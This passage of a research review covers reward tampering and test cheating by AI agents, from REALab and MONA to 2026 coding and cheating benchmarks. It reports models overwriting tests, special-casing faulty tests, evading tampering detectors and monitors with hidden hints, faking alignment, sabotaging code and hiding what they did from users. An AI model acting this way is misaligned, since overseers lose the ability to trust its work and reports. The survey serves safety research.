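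Even under the assumption, small details of the algorithm matter. The researchers also built a version based on Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action. As the agent's policy changes during training, it goes through periods when it tampers often and queries about tampering are also common. These queries therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, although neither causes the other. The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to ratings of rarely queried actions. In a simple test with two actions, the corrected version preferred the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without the correction and 0% without decoupling.

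### Experiments with a reward made of blocks

Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world without such a channel. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts every later reading.

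Uesato and colleagues trained several agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point. A large apple worth 10 points lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
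|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

*Results from Uesato and colleagues, averaged over two training runs.*

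The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% disturbance rate is roughly how often the blocks are moved by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate.

Approval without decoupling also greatly reduced tampering, probably because these agents ignored later rewards and so had no reason to look for the blocks. They still tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple. In one example, the agent gathered apples until it reached a block, threw the block to raise its rating, and then went back to gathering apples. The added benefit of decoupling therefore depends on how often agents come across chances to tamper while pursuing the goal in the ordinary way.

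The penalty for detected tampering failed in a way that resembles the concealed cheating in Hochberg's model. The detector caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on unusually good supervision. The ratings came from a network the researchers had trained with secure rewards, and it rated every action the agent asked about. Human supervisors would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results, and they could rate far fewer actions than the network did, because each agent trained for up to about 100 million steps.

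### Why bias is harder to handle than noise

Some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Averaging the readings from many visits would help if the sensor were just noisy, but every visit gives the same false reading, so more data only makes the robot more confident in it.

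Without any limit on which rewards may be false, the robot can't solve this problem by reasoning either, since the reward for showering or the reward for baking a cake might be false. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in this case, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. Even an agent that knows only a few states are corrupt and treats rewards purely as evidence can do almost as badly as possible, because its only evidence about each state's reward comes from that state.

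Learning about a state's reward from other states can solve the problem. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent can learn about both rewards from either state. If the reports from both states give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, the reports must be true, since a false one would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would see only each state's report about its own reward, so it couldn't rule out that both rewards are 0 or that both are 1.

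More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. If up to three states could be corrupt, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four are true. The safe state might be a laboratory where people carefully evaluate what the agent did elsewhere. This doesn't help if those people make the same mistake every time.

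### Choosing at random among good options

When better data isn't available, an agent can limit the damage by not maximising reward. In the version Everitt and colleagues analyse, a *quantilising* agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward above some threshold, and picks one of them at random.

In the researchers' analysis, rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that 0.1% of states are corrupt and that good states are common: at least 10% of states are truly worth more than 0.9, at least 3% more than 0.97, and so on. The researchers set the threshold at 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states are truly worth more than that, so corrupt states make up at most about 3.2% of the list the agent picks from. The agent therefore has at least a 96.8% chance of picking a state truly worth at least 0.968, which makes its average true reward at least about 0.94. An agent that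 always chose the highest observed reward could get almost no true reward.

This guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common. The formula allows a loss of up to 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are. The guarantee also requires many good states, which a hard task may not have.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. A few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard Q-learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. An agent that chose its actions partly at random, but favoured those with higher observed rewards, earned 0.11. The quantilising agent earned 0.77, but its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there.

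Quantilising still lets tampering raise the reward, but it limits how hard the agent searches for high-scoring outcomes. Skalse and colleagues left this open as one route to a guarantee. Quantilising is poorly suited to an agent that can tamper from anywhere, because corrupt outcomes aren't rare when every task offers a way to overwrite the score, and a random choice among high-scoring outcomes will often pick one.

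### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

The approval agents in REALab didn't seek out the blocks, because nothing that happened after the current step counted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies this idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

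MONA removes the incentive for *multi-step* reward hacks, in which an early step sets up a false reward for a later one. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal influence diagram, in which no path runs from later states and rewards to what the agent maximises at the current step. A path still runs through the overseer, so the agent has a reason to make a step look more useful to the overseer than it is.

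In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. The researchers rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but not for being thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns an average of 0.6 on thorough tests and 0.95 on trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.95 rather than 1.6. MONA doesn't count the code's reward when scoring the tests, so both kinds earn 1 point and the model has no reason to make the tests trivial.

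The model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, for instance because every test had the same answer. Its recorded reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less recorded reward but wrote better code.

The second experiment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely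 detected this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

The monitor may not have caused the hidden hints. The researchers once accidentally reversed its penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used hints. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but there was usually a planning range in which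 it did so without cheating.

### What MONA costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

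MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. A coding agent would gain immediately from overwriting a test result in one command if the reward for that step depended on the result. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps, but the overseer must be able to judge each one.

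The overseer's forecast must also not depend on the actual outcome. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision and its success was used as the approval. The model soon learned to hint at nationality to the copy, because the trial run once again let the outcome affect the reward for the earlier step.

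Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how the method depends on the overseer. Using the original team's released result files, Heath confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. This check of the original analysis did not involve a new training run.

Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with ones from simple trained classifiers. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to push in the two that cheating requires. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or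 bring the cheating back.

### Closing one route at a time

Developers can also remove a path directly by repairing the flaw that an agent exploits. The agent then gains nothing from concealment, as in Hochberg's model when all cheating loses its reward.

Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this work on a large scale. Xiaomi trained two language models mostly on coding tasks, many of which asked them to fix bugs in public software projects. In early experiments, the models often looked for the published fix instead. One installed a newer release of the software and read its source code, and another downloaded the corrected file from the project's website. This is specification gaming rather than tampering, but the process of correcting either would be much the same.

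Xiaomi first cleaned the environments. It deleted build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that might reveal the answer, removed all later versions from each project's history, and cut off network access. It then had a separate "hack agent" look for remaining flaws. The agent found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen during training, and each round of repairs exposed more. Xiaomi continued until the hack agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

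During training, a grader model examined the attempts at many of the coding tasks and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. Both models trained with all these defences at once, so the figure doesn't show how much each defence contributed. It also leaves out any cheating that the grader missed, and zeroing the reward for confirmed hacks favours hacks that the grader can't confirm. Even 2% could be a large number of hacks, since each training step used about 25,000 attempts.

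Searching for flaws one by one can't guarantee that none remain. If the hack agent fails to find another exploit, any that remain are ones it couldn't find in the time it had. The model in training may become better at finding them. During training, the larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi kept auditing the model's attempts because it expected new shortcuts to appear.

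## Do trained models respond to the size of the incentive?

Fines, hidden criteria and smaller rewards deter a planner because it compares what it would gain by tampering with what it would give up. A trained model may never make that comparison. If it tampers out of habit, changing the stakes after training may have no effect on its behavior.

### Habits and goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce agents that pursue reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may later work out that it could get the reward by pressing the button itself. But training strengthens the thinking that led to past rewards, and the robot has never earned reward by thinking about reward, so it has no motive to press the button.

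Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses to get reward without finishing the task rather than finish the task without reward. Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce such agents because it selects for high reward, arguing that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies high reward, including doing the task. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things.

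Turner acknowledges that the argument is limited to policy-gradient training, and that an agent that already thinks about reward when it succeeds may come to value it. Turner also hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This may be the biggest gap, because a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and test suites before its first attempt at a task, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

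In Anthropic's 2024 *Sycophancy to subterfuge* experiment, a model trained in milder cheats rewrote its own reward in only about 0.14% of trials, which isn't how a reward optimizer would behave. But a model without that training never did so, which suggests that the training taught something broader than the cheats it rewarded.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking carried over more widely to other behavior. They taught a model about reward hacks and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where it learned to hack. The model also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests but not when it worked as an agent.

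Whether hacking spread to other misbehaviour depended on how the prompt described it. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour almost disappeared. Anthropic has confirmed that it uses this method to train Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. A hack earned the same reward under either prompt, so the size of the incentive can't explain the difference. Turner's account, that reward strengthens the thinking behind a hack, can explain it. That thinking might be "I'm breaking the rules" under one prompt and "I'm doing as I was told" under the other. Halving the reward for hacks while still describing them as forbidden might therefore do little to limit the spread.

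### Beliefs about the grader

Newer evidence suggests that some models do pursue what they think earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed about its grader (whatever scores its work). They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences.

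The researchers then compared how the two copies wrote code. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 40%, the *grader gap* is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Whether it kept the promise depended on if it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

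The method also passed a check on a model whose tendencies were already known. The gap was 33 points for an open model and 86 points for a version of it that other researchers had trained to reward hack.

These results are hard to explain if the models never take reward into account. But the documents described what graders reward, not how much, so a model that responds when a different behaviour earns the reward might still ignore a halving of the reward. The results also don't show that models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants a good grade only to avoid modification, and such a model may not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

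### Loosening the link during or after training

Both views imply that a looser link can matter during training, because reward determines what training strengthens. They disagree about the effect of changing the link after training.

| View | Link loosened during training | Link loosened only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts from habit | Tampering spreads less if its lead over honest work shrinks | No change, unless the model's instructions or surroundings also change |
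| The model pursues reward | The same, and the model may also learn that tampering earns little | Tampering falls if the model knows about the change and the remaining gain no longer outweighs the disadvantages |

Suppose a model learned to overwrite tests when passing them earned a reward of 1. The developer then announces that a pass now earns 0.1 and that the expected penalty for tampering is 0.3. The model should stop tampering if it pursues reward and believes the announcement, but carry on if it acts from habit.

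The views also differ about the opposite sequence, in which the link is so loose during training that tampering is never worthwhile, but the stakes rise later. If the model acts from habit, it should stay honest, because it never developed a habit of tampering. A model that had only learned that tampering wasn't worthwhile might start once it is.

A third possibility is that a model mostly does what it thinks its instructions ask. The wording of the task would then matter more than the size of the incentive.

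### Coding tasks with a faulty test

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One of the tests contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. For example, one program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, but also said that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed.

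Five models attempted every task under three levels of pressure: none, a history of repeated failure and criticism, and a threat of shutdown. In half of the 600 attempts, the models also saw a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the tests or made its program pass the faulty test. The researchers later added two more models as an exploratory extension.

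| Model | Cheated, all attempts | Without auditor notice | With auditor notice | Cheating attempts clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 69% | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

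*Results from Ozer and Nti. The last column is the share of cheating attempts in which the model's report clearly explained the conflict.*

Most of the cheating was specification gaming. The original five models tampered with the test file in only 27 of 264 cheating attempts. In the rest, the model changed its own program to satisfy the faulty test, for example by adding a special case for that input.

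Ozer and Nti preregistered the predictions that pressure would increase cheating and the notice would reduce it. Both effects went in the predicted direction, with pressure multiplying the odds of cheating by 1.76 and the notice multiplying them by 0.60. Neither effect was statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses at once (adjusted p = 0.093 for both).

Incentives could still have an effect, since the 95% confidence interval for pressure runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the odds. Two of the five models never cheated under any condition, so the estimates depend on the other three.

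Some analyses outside the registered plan suggest that the averages hide large differences. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure raised the rate of cheating from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. A model that weighed the consequences for itself would presumably care more about shutdown than about repeated failure. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may take such a threat as a sign that somebody is testing them. The models may also have inferred from the history of failure that the user wasn't satisfied with honest attempts.

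The auditor notice seemed to deter Kimi and GPT-5.6 but not DeepSeek or Qwen. With the notice, however, DeepSeek considered detection in 53% of its cheating attempts, up from 18%, and Qwen in 62%, up from 17%. In one attempt, Qwen edited the test and reasoned that a human auditor should understand why.

The models' stated attitudes predicted poorly which of them the notice would deter. In a separate set of hypothetical dilemmas, DeepSeek and Qwen gave the risk of getting caught as their reason for refusing a shortcut more often than the other models did. GPT-5.6 mostly gave moral reasons and never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, yet it cheated in 86% of the coding attempts and responded to the notice.

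### Incentive or ambiguous instruction?

In a follow-up, Ozer and Nti told all seven models that "the specification takes priority" if a test contradicts it. None cheated in 280 attempts, with or without a history of failure. Without this instruction, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of the matching attempts.

This suggests that much of the original cheating came from how the models resolved an ambiguous instruction. The researchers had asked for a program that followed the specification and passed every test, but it was impossible to do both. Kimi usually chose to pass the tests and then told the user exactly what it had done, which looks more like questionable judgement than an attempt to collect an undeserved reward. A model determined to pass would have had little reason to stop cheating, since the instructions still said that acceptance required passing all the tests.

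The follow-up doesn't rule out incentives, though, because besides settling the priority, the added text told the models not to fit their code to the faulty test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. An honest report may therefore have become as good as passing the test. In Hochberg's model of concealed cheating, rewarding honest reports has the same effect on an agent that cares only about reward. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test stating the priority and making honest failure acceptable separately.

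Ambiguity also can't explain why models hid what they did. The five models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of cheating attempts, and called their own approach a hack or cheating in 34%. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict to the user, and in about half of its attempts it described the program as if the code followed the specification.

### Reminders, wording and suspicion

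*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids openly contradictory tasks. It gives agents difficult work in settings that imply honesty is expected, such as a job interview or a competition, and plants a clue to a way of cheating, such as the location of another candidate's story or the coordinates of a photograph. Nine agents' average cheating scores across ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Most of the planted opportunities involve copying answers, so these scores also mainly measure specification gaming.

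The researchers then added one of two short reminders to the prompt.

| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

*Average cheating scores from Phan and colleagues.*

Neither reminder changed the reward for a successful answer, yet three of the four agents cheated much less. The reminders may still have worked partly as deterrents because, as Phan and colleagues point out, an explicit ban signals that someone may be checking for that behaviour. Less direct wording may also have less effect. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a prompt stressing valid results cut reward hacking by only 6 percentage points from an average above 50%.

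Changing how a task is described can matter as much as adding a reminder. In a chess test with access to a chess engine, the stated aim in the original prompt was to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to describe a test of chess ability against other players, the rates fell to 15% and 0%, although each figure comes from only 20 games. The opponent was the same, so winning honestly was no easier. The new wording may have made it clearer that the agent was supposed to choose its own moves, or it may have made winning seem less essential.

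Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% of episodes without any stated suspicion. If fear of detection prevented cheating, we would expect the opposite. This comparison isn't an experiment, however. An agent has to find a planted shortcut before it can suspect that the shortcut is bait, so the suspicious agents probably had more opportunities to cheat. An agent can also suspect a test without expecting a penalty for cheating.

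### Higher stakes and blocked routes

Other researchers have described higher stakes in the prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play puzzle games such as Wordle, where they could cheat by reading a hidden answer file or exploiting a bug in the game's code. In some games, the researchers told each model just to win. In others, they told it that it would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that it would be replaced if it lost. The stakes made little difference to how often the models cheated, though Claude and Gemini cheated less when the stakes were higher. Instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models.

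*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed effects when seven models filled in records, such as tax returns, from given facts. Adding a sentence that linked the outcome to the interests of the model's role, or of the person it represented, lowered the average rate of false records from 36.7% to 32.5%. The rate fell in 16 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, rose in seven and stayed the same in twelve. Notices that someone might check the record had no consistent effect.

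Models do cheat more when honest work can't succeed. In another of Qi and colleagues' tasks, a model had a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. When the normal tool failed permanently instead of temporarily, models used the risky tool more often in 18 of 21 combinations and less often in none. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style computer tasks with a forbidden shortcut. Blocking the permitted route raised use of the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, while describing success as critical had no comparable effect. Roth and colleagues also found that models cheated more in harder games.

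The best evidence that models respond to the gain from cheating may come from tasks where honest work is bound to fail. Cheating on these tasks turns a fail into a pass, whereas it only saves effort when honest work would succeed anyway. But a model that had simply learned to try something else after a failure would also cheat more on these tasks, and training on hard tasks could easily reward that habit.

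Rewards promised in a prompt may have little effect because the model never receives them. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that an incentive has to change something the agent can use, such as its computing budget or permissions, and that a promise doesn't. In Su's 240 runs with two models, incentive wording had no detectable effect on task success (p = 0.62), but the experiment didn't measure cheating.

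Games with numerical payoffs allow a more precise test, though again not of tampering. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every penalty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number. The models' cooperation depended on that number, although it shouldn't affect a rational player. Similarly, flattening shouldn't affect a planner whose only disincentives are deductions from its reward.

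Language models may also ignore penalties that people respond to. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players repeatedly choose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Once players could punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while those of language models fell slightly. Even a model that tries to exploit a penalty rule may do it badly. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a model told to lie only as much as a penalty-free margin allowed lied far more than that. Precise thresholds such as c/β may therefore predict little about what current models do.

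### Changing the reward during training

A limited search found no experiment that varied the size, probability or noisiness of the reward for tampering and measured how often a model then tampered. The studies that tell a model the stakes are only a partial substitute, because they can show whether a trained model reacts to a described incentive but not how training with a different reward would have changed it. Many of their results also come from models that never cheat or always cheat, so changing the stakes could move the cheating rate in only one direction.

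Some training experiments come closer, because they vary the penalty, the chance of detection or the noise. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a reliable verifier checks some of the attempts that pass a weaker one. The audits suppressed hacking when a caught hack received a reward of 2b − a, but not when they only cancelled its reward. Here a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing, so if a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a caught hack earns −1.

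The average reward for a hack helps to explain this. If audits catch half of all hacks and only cancel their reward, a hack still earns 0.5 on average, more than an honest failure. The penalty lowers that average to 0. The method also audits groups with few passes first, because an undetected hack gains the largest advantage there. The experiments used small models, started after hacking had emerged and lasted only 40 steps, so they don't show whether the hacking would have returned.

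*hacktrace* (2026) penalizes a model in proportion to a monitor's suspicion score for cheating. Without the penalty, 82–91% of an 8-billion-parameter model's passing solutions were cheats. With it, honest solutions that also passed a hidden check rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%. The model evaded a simpler monitor based on word frequencies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which Hochberg cites, varied the share of deceptive answers that the detector caught from 35% to 99.8%, with more false alarms at higher detection rates.

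These experiments show that penalties and detection can affect what a model learns, but not whether the trained model weighs the penalty, because an effect during training is consistent with both views. A better test would be to train a model to tamper, tell it that the reward or the penalty had changed, and measure its behaviour before any further training.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared random errors in the reward with a systematic flaw. They trained a small model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, on tasks where a program could calculate exactly which facts mattered. One flawed scoring method didn't penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one case it cited eight facts when only three mattered. Its recorded score reached 0.94, while the true quality of its explanations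 fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

Random errors in recording which facts the model had cited only weakened learning. But each run had one kind of fault, so the researchers never added noise to the method that rewarded padding. The experiment therefore shows that noise is less harmful than an exploitable flaw, but not whether noise would discourage a model from exploiting one.
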